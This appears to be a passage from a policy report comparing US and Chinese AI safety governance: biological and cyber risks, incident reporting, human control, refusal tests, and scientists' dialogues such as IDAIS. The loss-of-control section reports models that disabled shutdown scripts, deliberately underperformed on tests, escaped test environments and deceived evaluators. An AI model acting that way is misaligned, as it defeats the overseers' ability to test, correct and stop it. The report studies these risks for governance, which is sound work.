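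The two sides differ over what to do about it. TC260 proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data, while American evaluators test what the finished model can do. Suppose a developer follows TC260's advice and removes every paper on dangerous viruses before training. An evaluator then connects the model to a search engine and asks for help with a pathogen, and the model finds the missing papers online and explains them well. Filtering the training data doesn't prevent this, and TC260 had itself warned about systems that look up documents as they answer.

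Even so, this is the firmest common ground of the four. Both countries belong to the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, which oblige them to stop anyone on their territory from making such weapons, though they have no common legal duty about the AI models themselves.

Both governments have written more about AI-enabled cyberattacks than about biological weapons. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that people can now launch complex attacks with plain-language instructions, that defences based on fixed rules may fail, and that an AI agent with a legitimate task may attack a system on its own initiative to complete that task. Trump's order is almost entirely about cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

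Because the order focuses on hacking, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

A shared test is also hardest to imagine here. The NSA runs the American benchmark, but its work includes breaking into foreign networks, so it is unlikely to show Beijing which attacks it thinks an AI model should be able to perform. On the Chinese side, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that the country still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails, polluted training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components.

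**Loss of control.** The Chinese framework, which China's internet regulator oversaw, discusses this risk explicitly, while the American order does not mention it. The framework's concerns match those of American safety researchers. TC260 lists models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box in version 3.0 describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did badly on tests, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems. The preface adds that AI is beginning to improve itself at a growing pace, and that people may not be able to foresee or steer where this leads.

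Version 2.0 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These remedies lag behind the risks, because one click may not work on a model that rewrites its own shutdown script.

**Incident reporting.** Both countries require some companies to report some incidents quickly. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. China's national rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour and most other network operators four.

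The Chinese deadlines are tighter, but they cover different incidents. If a model in a laboratory deceived its engineers during ordinary work, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, and they caught it before it harmed any network, a Californian company would have to report it but a Chinese company probably would not. If ransomware shut down a hospital, the Chinese rules would apply whether or not the attackers had used AI, while SB 53 usually would not. China's generative AI measures include an AI-specific reporting duty, but it concerns illegal content. None of these laws provides for sharing reports with the other country, so the incident channel would have to do that.

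### Who is in control, and of what

American and Chinese officials both endorse some form of human control, but neither government has defined it. Apollo Research's *Technical AI Governance* noted in November 2025 that policymakers still had no uniform definition of loss of control either.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory sets an AI agent to work on its next model, and over a weekend the agent designs and runs 4,000 experiments. On Monday a researcher reads a two-page summary and approves the result. She had human control in the sense that she could have stopped the agent at any moment. But she chose none of the experiments and could not have checked more than a handful, so probably nobody had control in the sense of understanding the process well enough to correct it.

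Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework leaned towards giving people the power to stop an AI system, asking that they keep the final decision at critical stages. Under that rule, a system could work unsupervised all weekend as long as somebody approved the work on Monday. An American company could accept the same rule without changing anything it does, so the rule is easy to agree on but would not achieve much.

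It also matters whose control is at stake. California's lawmakers had in mind control by a model's developer or user. Sheehan and Singer suggest that for the Chinese Communist Party, AI that escapes human control has also escaped the party's control. If a Chinese company refused a ministry's order to alter its model, the company would still control the model in California's sense, but the ministry might well feel that control had been lost.

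American and Chinese positions on autonomous weapons also leave room for interpretation. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets commanders decide what is appropriate. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. China told UN arms talks in 2022 that the weapons it considered unacceptable would, among other features, operate with no human intervention at all and be impossible to switch off. That description would not cover a drone that selects its own targets but has an off switch.

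A promise narrower than general human control would be easier to test. The two governments could agree to give a model a long task, order it to stop halfway through, repeat this a thousand times under varied conditions, and count how often it stops. This would measure only a small part of what people mean by human control, but both governments would at least be measuring the same thing.

### Similar principles, different duties

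The US and Chinese governments' ethical principles for AI also look similar, partly because few people would argue against a value like fairness. They differ on what obligations each party has, and to whom.

China has the broader privacy law on paper, while the United States relies on state laws and federal laws for particular sectors. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people rights against companies that misuse their data, and TC260 lists unlawful collection and leaks among the risks of AI. But the Chinese law gives state agencies wide discretion, and most American critics object to state surveillance. Each country could truthfully say that it protects privacy better than the other, China against companies and the United States against the state.

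Fairness has a similar split. TC260 names algorithmic bias as a risk, and the generative AI measures tell providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other traits. Yet the *New York Times* reported in 2019 that Chinese police were using facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many facial recognition algorithms wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's critique, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites this finding and objects that Trump's order leaves out lending, hiring and health care, where similar patterns exist. Trump had also told agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a rule that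 looks neutral harms one group more than others. Few programmers set out to discriminate, so most algorithmic bias takes this form.

Most of this overlap would be hard to turn into a joint obligation, and China's newest ethics guidelines would not help much. TC260's May 2026 guidelines cover personal data, automated decisions, labelling and algorithms, but SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) notes that they create no new rules.

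Human responsibility is the easiest ethical principle for the two governments to share, since neither is inclined to accept blaming the AI as a defence. Trump's order tells prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and TC260 wants clear duties for developers, service providers and users.

Access for poorer countries is harder to agree on, because each government treats it as a contest for customers and friends. Li Yangchun, who works at a research institute under the Chinese internet regulator, told 央广网 that China attached importance to helping the Global South build its AI capacity. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and that the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on "AI opportunity" in June. They also report that the American speaker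 at the UN's July dialogue stressed adoption, growth and liberty.

Version 3.0 of the framework also lists export controls by "individual countries" as a safety risk, because they can cut off chips and software. Listing them seems less strange in Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. An American negotiator who agreed to discuss "AI safety" might find chip restrictions on the agenda, and the Chinese side could cite the published framework to justify including them.

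### A chatbot that declines to answer

Most Americans would call it censorship if a chatbot refused to discuss what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, but a Chinese regulator would consider that a safe answer.

In China, such refusals are part of a test. TC260's basic requirements for generative AI services, published in 2024, call for each provider to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it gets. To guard against excessive caution, the committee also required a second bank of 500 questions on subjects that include China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. To pass, a model therefore has to discuss politics acceptably rather than avoid the subject.

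The US Constitution would stop the government from imposing that test on a private company, though the company could choose to avoid the subject. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, which requires someone to judge what is neutral. But the order sets conditions for government contracts and does not restrict what people may ask a chatbot at home.

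This bears on safety because Chinese companies use much the same training to block dangerous information and censored political content. Version 3.0 describes attacks that get past a model's guardrails and make it produce "illegal information". In China that phrase covers both a recipe for nerve gas and a forbidden account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

A joint test of whether models refuse dangerous requests could give the less safe model a higher score. Suppose it contains 50 questions about weapons and 50 about politics. An American model refuses 49 of the weapons questions and answers every political one, so it scores 49%. A Chinese model refuses 40 weapons questions and 49 political ones, so it scores 89%. The Chinese model looks much safer, although it gave weapons advice ten times and the American model did so once. Scoring only the questions that both governments want refused would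 fix this. The governments would have to agree on those questions before anyone ran the test, but they could keep the same testing software and disagree about everything else.

### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The United States and China have already tried to set common AI principles for the whole world. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-led one on helping countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and each country supported the other's resolution.

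The American-led resolution emphasizes human rights. It calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, and says that people should have the same rights online as offline. It does not mention the trade restrictions that trouble China. The Chinese-led resolution repeats some of the language on rights but is mostly about skills, infrastructure and aid, and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". It does not explain in detail how to make a model safe.

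Both resolutions exclude military AI, and neither singles out biological weapons or loss of control, the main dangers a joint safety policy would address. The two governments reached consensus by each letting the other write about the subject it preferred.

The 2024 resolution may also no longer reflect what Washington wants. The Biden administration wrote it, and the current administration puts much less weight on rights in AI policy.

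### How much the official words prove

Two publications from 2026 are more hopeful about the record. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence*, a 90-page study from a think tank in Mumbai, finds that the major powers are moving towards complementary safeguards against the most extreme risks. It examines what governments already do instead of what they ought to do, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*. Besides the United States and China, it covers the European Union and countries such as India, Brazil and South Korea, and it identifies four common concerns: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. The group proposes a Global Compact to set minimum safeguards. At the launch, its president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested extra scrutiny for models trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations and a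 register of dangerous incidents, ICT4Peace reports.

Looking at existing policies is a sensible way to find overlap, but it can make weak measures look strong. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes, draws on the group's findings and is an example of this problem. It calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement. Its evidence is Trump's voluntary scheme, the TC260 standards, and a framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI, which is the lab's own policy, not Chinese law. Tanner and colleagues point out that Trump's order never directly mentions testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days of access beyond identifying which models it covers. Their reading is slightly strict, since a benchmark of hacking ability is a kind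 of test, but that benchmark covers only one of four dangers.

The agreement on computing power is also doubtful. According to GCSP, TC260 has a special tier for systems near 10²⁶ operations. But in the principles of version 3.0, TC260 grades risk by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, rather than by a count of operations.

Mass manipulation is probably the least convincing item on the group's list, because the group worries about damage to democratic processes while Beijing worries first about threats to the party's authority. For example, if an exile group used AI to send millions of Chinese citizens persuasive messages in favour of free elections, Beijing would call it manipulation, but many in Washington would call it free speech.

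The other publication, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026), is a three-page memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. It compiles statements to show that China is willing to coordinate. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition would produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. China's UN ambassador said in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Seven of the memo's twelve entries record statements or commitments by the Chinese state, and most of the rest come from scholars such as Yi Zeng, who has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction.

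MIRI chose these statements because they were promising. It did not set out to collect discouraging ones, or to show how often Chinese leaders talk about control compared with growth. The memo proves that senior Chinese officials have made promising statements repeatedly over several years, which rebuts any claim that they never do, but it cannot show how much they would give up for safety.

A sceptic would go further and say that official statements are nearly worthless as evidence of intent, because sounding responsible is easy for a government and may gain it support in poorer countries. The texts offer some support for this view. The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) presents the framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic initiative, and TC260 supplied an official English translation.

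Sheehan and Singer considered this objection to version 2.0 and concluded that the framework was mainly for readers in China. TC260 released that version at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a different AI initiative. More importantly, within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry out the framework, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

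In a July 2026 speech that MIRI quotes, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Two months later, TC260 put almost the same sentence into the principles of Version 3.0. In China's system, such repetition signals to officials and companies that the subject has the leader's approval, though TC260 may also just have been copying a slogan.

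The reply shows that Chinese officials treat the framework as a work plan as well as publicity. But the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer cited were about labelling AI-generated content, where safety coincides with the party's interest in controlling information. They judged that China still gave more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in speeches, and version 3.0 keeps AI innovation as the "first priority".

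The sceptic's argument also applies to Washington, where the president promises in his order to enhance "our global AI dominance" and leaves participation to the companies. A decision that required a sacrifice would be better evidence of intent. For instance, Beijing might hold back a popular Chinese model because it had failed a test for biological weapons, or Washington might hold back an American one for the same reason and tell Beijing why.

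## How scientists have pressed both governments

Scientists from both countries have been asking for such decisions since October 2023, when 19 researchers and policy experts met near Oxford and proposed shutting down any AI system that crossed an agreed red line. The second premise of the argument for a joint strategy is that agreement among scientists convinces both governments that the dangers are real and shared. Leading scientists in the two countries keep signing the same documents, which shows that they agree, but it is much harder to show that either government changed course as a result.

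### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Most of the joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The group has met five times.

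| Dialogue | Danger the signatories stressed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse now, loss of control later | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, shutdown of systems that cross red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five dangerous abilities or behaviours | A ban on each, with access to world markets for countries that enforce it |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophes that "could arrive at any time" | An international body, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
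| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI models | Red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups | Testing before release, and delay where a model is too dangerous |

The scientists who signed the Oxford statement called on governments to register every AI model above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023).

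They left the red lines themselves for the next meeting. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing group proposed that no AI system should:

- be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
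- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other four lines.

The last of these is the hardest to enforce, because a model that can consistently mislead its testers will pass their tests. The first depends on what counts as approval. A researcher who signs off on Monday morning on 4,000 experiments run over the weekend has arguably approved the improvement, but has done little to assist it.

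In Venice, the group turned to how developers and states could show that their AI is safe. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, prints the recommendations in full. Developers would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that their system is unlikely to cause harm, and independent experts might have to approve it before the most capable models went any further. The group also wanted new methods for states to check each other's safety claims without learning each other's secrets.

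Over the five meetings, the scientists described the danger as increasingly close. In Oxford they wrote of an existential risk "in the coming decades". In Shanghai they warned that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". In London they expected groups with minimal resources to gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, by April 2027.

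The scientists asked for milder measures as the danger came closer. The London group said that frontier models could now find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, which puts them at or near the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. The Oxford proposal would require governments to shut down any model that crossed that line, along with all its copies. The London group instead asked for tests, delayed release, and early access for people who defend computer networks. Anthropic had taken similar steps with Claude Mythos ten days before the meeting.

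A milder demand is easier for governments to accept, but the London group also made a stricter one. It wanted the thresholds for testing and delay to rest on a "legal compact", not only on voluntary promises. This demand concerns governments and developers, so each country could meet it with domestic law. The statement doesn't say whether the US and China should sign anything with each other.

The English and Chinese versions also differ slightly on this point. Both name the United States and China as having a particular responsibility for coordination. In English, the group recommends that states "commit to prevention efforts", which each could do alone. In the Chinese translation, printed in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the recommendation is that states commit to preventing the threats together, so an official who compared the two texts could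 choose the weaker English wording.

Chinese participation grew over the same period. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories for Oxford, 4 of whom worked at Chinese institutions, and 32 for Shanghai, 15 of whom did. The Shanghai location helped, but the kind of signatory also changed. The Beijing list includes the chief executive of the developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Shanghai list includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry that evaluates AI models and helps write standards.

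### The red lines call and the superintelligence statement

In September 2025, a much larger group launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. The call urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, no such agreement exists and no government is close to one.

CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* mentions Nobel laureates, former heads of state and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba among the initiative's supporters. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists more than 30 employees of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese supporters include Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University. Zeng Yi, who directs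 an AI safety institute in Beijing, added a statement of support.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, said the call represented "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM. There does seem to be a strong consensus that some things should be off limits, but the call lists risks without drawing any lines. Supporters of the idea tried to draw them at a workshop in Athens, where they raised seven areas, including children's safety, human rights, weapons and loss of control. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) cautions that the specific lines had notable support but not full consensus. Washington and Beijing would find it particularly hard to agree on the human rights line.

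A month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute published a statement with a simpler and more drastic demand. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing so. The institute reported that almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of October 2025.

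Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among them, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The Future of Life Institute also listed the AI executive Peng Zhang, apparently the chief executive of Zhipu AI. These signatures are more informative than most because the signatories went well beyond the policy of the Chinese government, which has never called for such a ban. But signing commits them to little. Zhipu AI kept building more capable models, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after their heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

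### Assessments without recommendations

A scientific assessment is supposed to show what the evidence supports, so it is more useful than a petition to an official who distrusts campaigners.

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the best known report, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), and 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the advisers. The American government declined to endorse this edition, although it had supported the first a year earlier.

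The experts had full discretion over what they wrote in the AI report, and the US government did not approve any of the text. That independence makes the findings more credible, but it also lets governments distance themselves from the findings. By contrast, governments approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. This process is slow and often weakens the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it afterwards.

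The UN's scientific panel has closer ties to governments but less freedom to make demands of them. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Assembly asked for findings that would be relevant to policy without prescribing any, so the panel's chairs declined to recommend policy when they presented its 2026 report. Bengio had just signed in London a set of detailed demands on both governments, but he could not repeat them as the panel's co-chair.

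The rule is sensible because opponents of a treaty would start to attack the panel's evidence if the panel recommended one. But the rule also means that a government can welcome the report and do nothing, and the US government has barely welcomed it. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part only at the working level in the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in July, sending a senior adviser from the White House science office.

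### How expert agreement could move a government

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, developed the best known theory of how scientists influence international policy. In 1992 he described an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a claim to useful knowledge about a problem. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, ways of testing those beliefs, and the policies they want. Haas argued that such groups matter most when leaders are uncertain, because leaders who do not understand a danger cannot work out what the national interest is.

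Haas's main example was pollution in the Mediterranean. Algeria's government at first suspected that pollution controls were a way to keep poor countries poor, but it accepted them after marine scientists gained influence within the administration. Haas found that the countries that took the strongest measures tended to be those where scientists held government posts. Scientists in such posts can draft rules themselves rather than rely on officials to remember their advice.

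AI scientists could influence the two governments by presenting AI risk as a shared problem. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported in September that each country saw the other as the problem, and a joint warning about criminals or runaway systems gives officials a different way to see it. Scientists can also draft wording in advance, so that officials with a week to prepare a summit have a draft to work from. After years of meetings, people on each side know whom to call. And a leader who wants to compromise can cite the scientists, which is safer than seeming to give way to a rival.

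The first of these can be added to the earlier example of the race. There, a country that raced alone scored 5 if winning was safe and 2 if it was dangerous. Suppose a government puts the probability that it is dangerous at *q*, while *p* is still the chance that the other side holds back. Racing alone is then worth 5 − 3*q* on average, and restraint is at least as good as racing when:

3*p* ≥ (5 − 3*q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)

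For any *q* above one third, this simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/(3*q* − 1).

In this example, a government that is certain of the danger will hold back if it sees at least a 50% chance that the other side will too. If it is 80% sure of the danger, it needs about a 71% chance. At two thirds, it needs to be certain that the other side will hold back, and below that it races regardless. Scientists who raised its estimate of the danger from 20% to 60% would therefore not have changed its policy. The exact threshold depends on invented scores, but the pattern explains how officials could take the warnings seriously and still race.

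Joint statements have an advantage over separate national ones because, if officials on both sides read them, each government knows the other has received the same warning.

### What the Pugwash conferences did

Advocates often compare IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for such meetings in 1955, and the first took place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and several other agreements. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

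Some Nobel laureates have been less positive about the period. A group that met on Vatican property in July 2026 wrote in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) that the world had once had a chance to avoid a permanent state of fear over nuclear weapons, but "we failed".

The test ban shows how hard it is to say what Pugwash caused. The negotiations had stalled over how to tell an underground test from an earthquake. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", which would record tremors without foreign staff. The idea reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who offered that December to accept three of them.

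But the two sides still disagreed about how many inspections to allow, and in 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which the black boxes would have monitored. Public fear of radioactive fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis probably did more than the boxes to bring the treaty about.

There is a stronger case that Pugwash had some influence over the treaty on missile defences. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, American scientists argued that such defences would make both sides build more missiles to overcome them. Many Soviet participants disagreed, and when the American defence secretary made the same case in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it. Yet Moscow agreed to talks the following year and signed in 1972. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed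 Forces* (1999), traces how the argument spread among Soviet scientists with access to the leadership. Others point out that Moscow had good reasons to sign whatever the scientists thought, because its own missile-defence system worked badly and an American programme threatened to outdo it.

Evangelista's broader finding is useful for judging IDAIS. In the centralised Soviet state, few outsiders could reach decision-makers, but an idea that reached them could become policy quickly. Outsiders got a hearing more easily in the United States, but had more trouble changing policy because Congress, the armed services and industry could all resist. More recent historians, including Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, have been warier of Pugwash members' accounts of their own success, and pay more attention to how governments on both sides used the conferences.

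Compared with Pugwash, it is too early to call IDAIS a failure, because eight years passed between the argument about missile defences and the treaty. But many Pugwash scientists had built weapons for their governments and still advised them, whereas private companies build today's frontier models and the best-known signatories of the AI statements mostly work at universities.

### Traces in Beijing

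The clearest trace of scientific influence in China is the phrase "always under human control". When Xi said in July 2026 that AI must remain so, he was repeating words that Chinese experts had put into an official document. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, chaired the body that issued a set of ethical norms for AI in 2021. One of the norms was to keep AI under human control at all times. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who also works at Tsinghua, had led a group that proposed "controllable" AI in 2019.

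The phrase has since become standard. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), which Shanghai hosts each summer, put it in its chair's statement, and Xi used a version of it at the White House. This is good evidence that Chinese experts can get wording into Xi's speeches, but poor evidence for the effect of joint statements with foreigners, because the wording is older than IDAIS. The phrase has also lasted partly because it doesn't commit anyone to specific action.

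In Venice, the scientists called AI *safety* a global public good, meaning that all countries benefit when one of them makes AI safer. The Chinese action plan of July 2025, reproduced by Geopolitechs, calls AI itself "a potential international public good". The scientists' phrase supports sharing safety research, while the plan's version mostly supports giving every country access to the technology. The Chinese government had used similar language about other technologies before, so the plan's wording may not have come from Venice at all.

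Still, the plan partly resembles the scientists' proposals. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that summer's Shanghai conference, lists the plan's safety measures, including joint platforms for safety tests whose results countries would recognise, and a system for sharing threat information. The Venice group had asked for mutual recognition of safety frameworks. Concordia's summary mentions no red lines, and the company notes that no government body had public responsibility for carrying out the plan.

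The scientists' efforts also helped produce an institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). China launched it in February 2025 as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people about its origins. They found that a small group of experts, including Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, had warned about catastrophic risks for years, met foreign colleagues at Bletchley and elsewhere, and then realized that China needed such a body to take part in international discussions. A panel in Beijing in June 2024 seems to have helped. Several Chinese speakers there warmed to the idea of a Chinese institute after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject.

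This partly matches the process Haas described. The British and American institutes test frontier models, while CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it showed few signs of testing models in China, though some of its member institutions run their own tests. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA largely to gain a place in international discussions. It gave the experts a platform, but it has no power to stop a model's release.

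The meetings with officials are harder to assess. IDAIS reports that after the Beijing dialogue the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". That is the organiser's description, and the officials may just have been polite to famous guests. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the Beijing and Shanghai statements, met Chen Jining, who runs the Communist Party in Shanghai and is one of the 24 members of its Politburo. Hinton also met a vice minister of science. Concordia thinks he probably raised loss of control, but notes that the official summaries do not mention specific risks.

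A more suggestive case in Concordia's newsletter is that of Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, in his first public comments on frontier AI safety, he warned an audience in Shanghai that AI that directs its own training could develop in ways humans cannot predict or control. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing, but if he did, China's most powerful officials have heard the scientists' main worry from a Chinese adviser.

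The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest in adopting the red lines, and two of its researchers signed the Venice statement. Its July 2025 framework sets red lines and earlier warning levels for hacking, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception, and the laboratory's staff tested 18 leading models against them. These red lines overlap closely with the Beijing list. This shows considerable influence on researchers, but no Chinese regulator has made the laboratory's red lines compulsory.

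### Traces in Washington

The Trump administration has refused to endorse one assessment and voted against the membership of the other, so scientists have had to look for other ways to influence American policy. The longest-running is a dialogue on AI and national security, begun in 2019, between the Brookings Institution and the centre that Fu leads at Tsinghua. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says these discussions "helped lay the groundwork" for the official talks in Geneva in May 2024.

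That is plausible, because the participants included former officials who knew what each side could discuss. But Biden and Xi had already agreed at Woodside to hold the talks, and the mismatched delegations in Geneva suggest that the groundwork had not produced a common agenda. The dialogue's better achievement may be that it continued after the official talks stopped. *From Geneva* (Brookings, June 2026), by two American participants, looks back on seven years of the dialogue and also discusses the two countries' common concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a Brookings report from the same year on the danger from non-state actors, which the presidents chose to address in September.

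Zeng and Xue made their case more publicly on 29 April 2026, in a streamed panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. According to MIRI, Zeng told him that nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept from causing catastrophe, or a practical way to do it. Xue said that regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Chinese government advisers rarely appeal directly to an American senator and his audience. But Sanders belongs to the Senate minority and is one of Trump's fiercest critics, so his support probably did little to persuade the White House.

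Arguments from security seem to have a better chance there. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July several former officials argued for talks because Washington would gain insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A sceptical administration can accept that reasoning without believing any scientist's forecast. But Chinese officials can read it too, and if they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will be less frank about the failures that the scientists want the two sides to discuss.

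By Haas's standard, the scientists are in a weak position in Washington. They can publish, testify and advise, but few of those who signed the joint statements help draft federal policy. More of them help draft policy in Beijing, though on terms the Communist Party sets.

### Scientists and the cyber alarm

Comparing events before and after Claude Mythos gives a rough idea of how much the scientists achieved on their own. Between the Geneva talks and April 2026, they issued the Venice and Shanghai statements, the red lines call, the superintelligence statement and two editions of the International AI Safety Report. None of these led to a second round of official talks. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives 7 April as the date Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. The US and Chinese presidents discussed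 AI within six weeks of that date.

The London dialogue, which focused on cyberattacks by non-state groups, took place from 17 to 19 April, after the alarm had begun, so it could not have caused the alarm. In July, the Shanghai conference's statement mentioned that frontier AI might threaten critical infrastructure, a point that could have come from the scientists in London, from Anthropic or from the news.

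It is hard to isolate the effect of a working model that could break into banks, because Trump and Xi had planned to meet in Beijing anyway and the trade truce had made it easier to add new subjects. Even so, another open letter seems unlikely to have had the same effect.

The scientists may have influenced the form of the response, the incident channel. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the plan in September as a notification system for incidents that threaten national security. The Venice group had already asked for incident reporting and contingency plans in 2024. In July 2025, Concordia, Carnegie, Oxford and two Tsinghua centres held a closed workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, more than a year before the presidents announced their channel.

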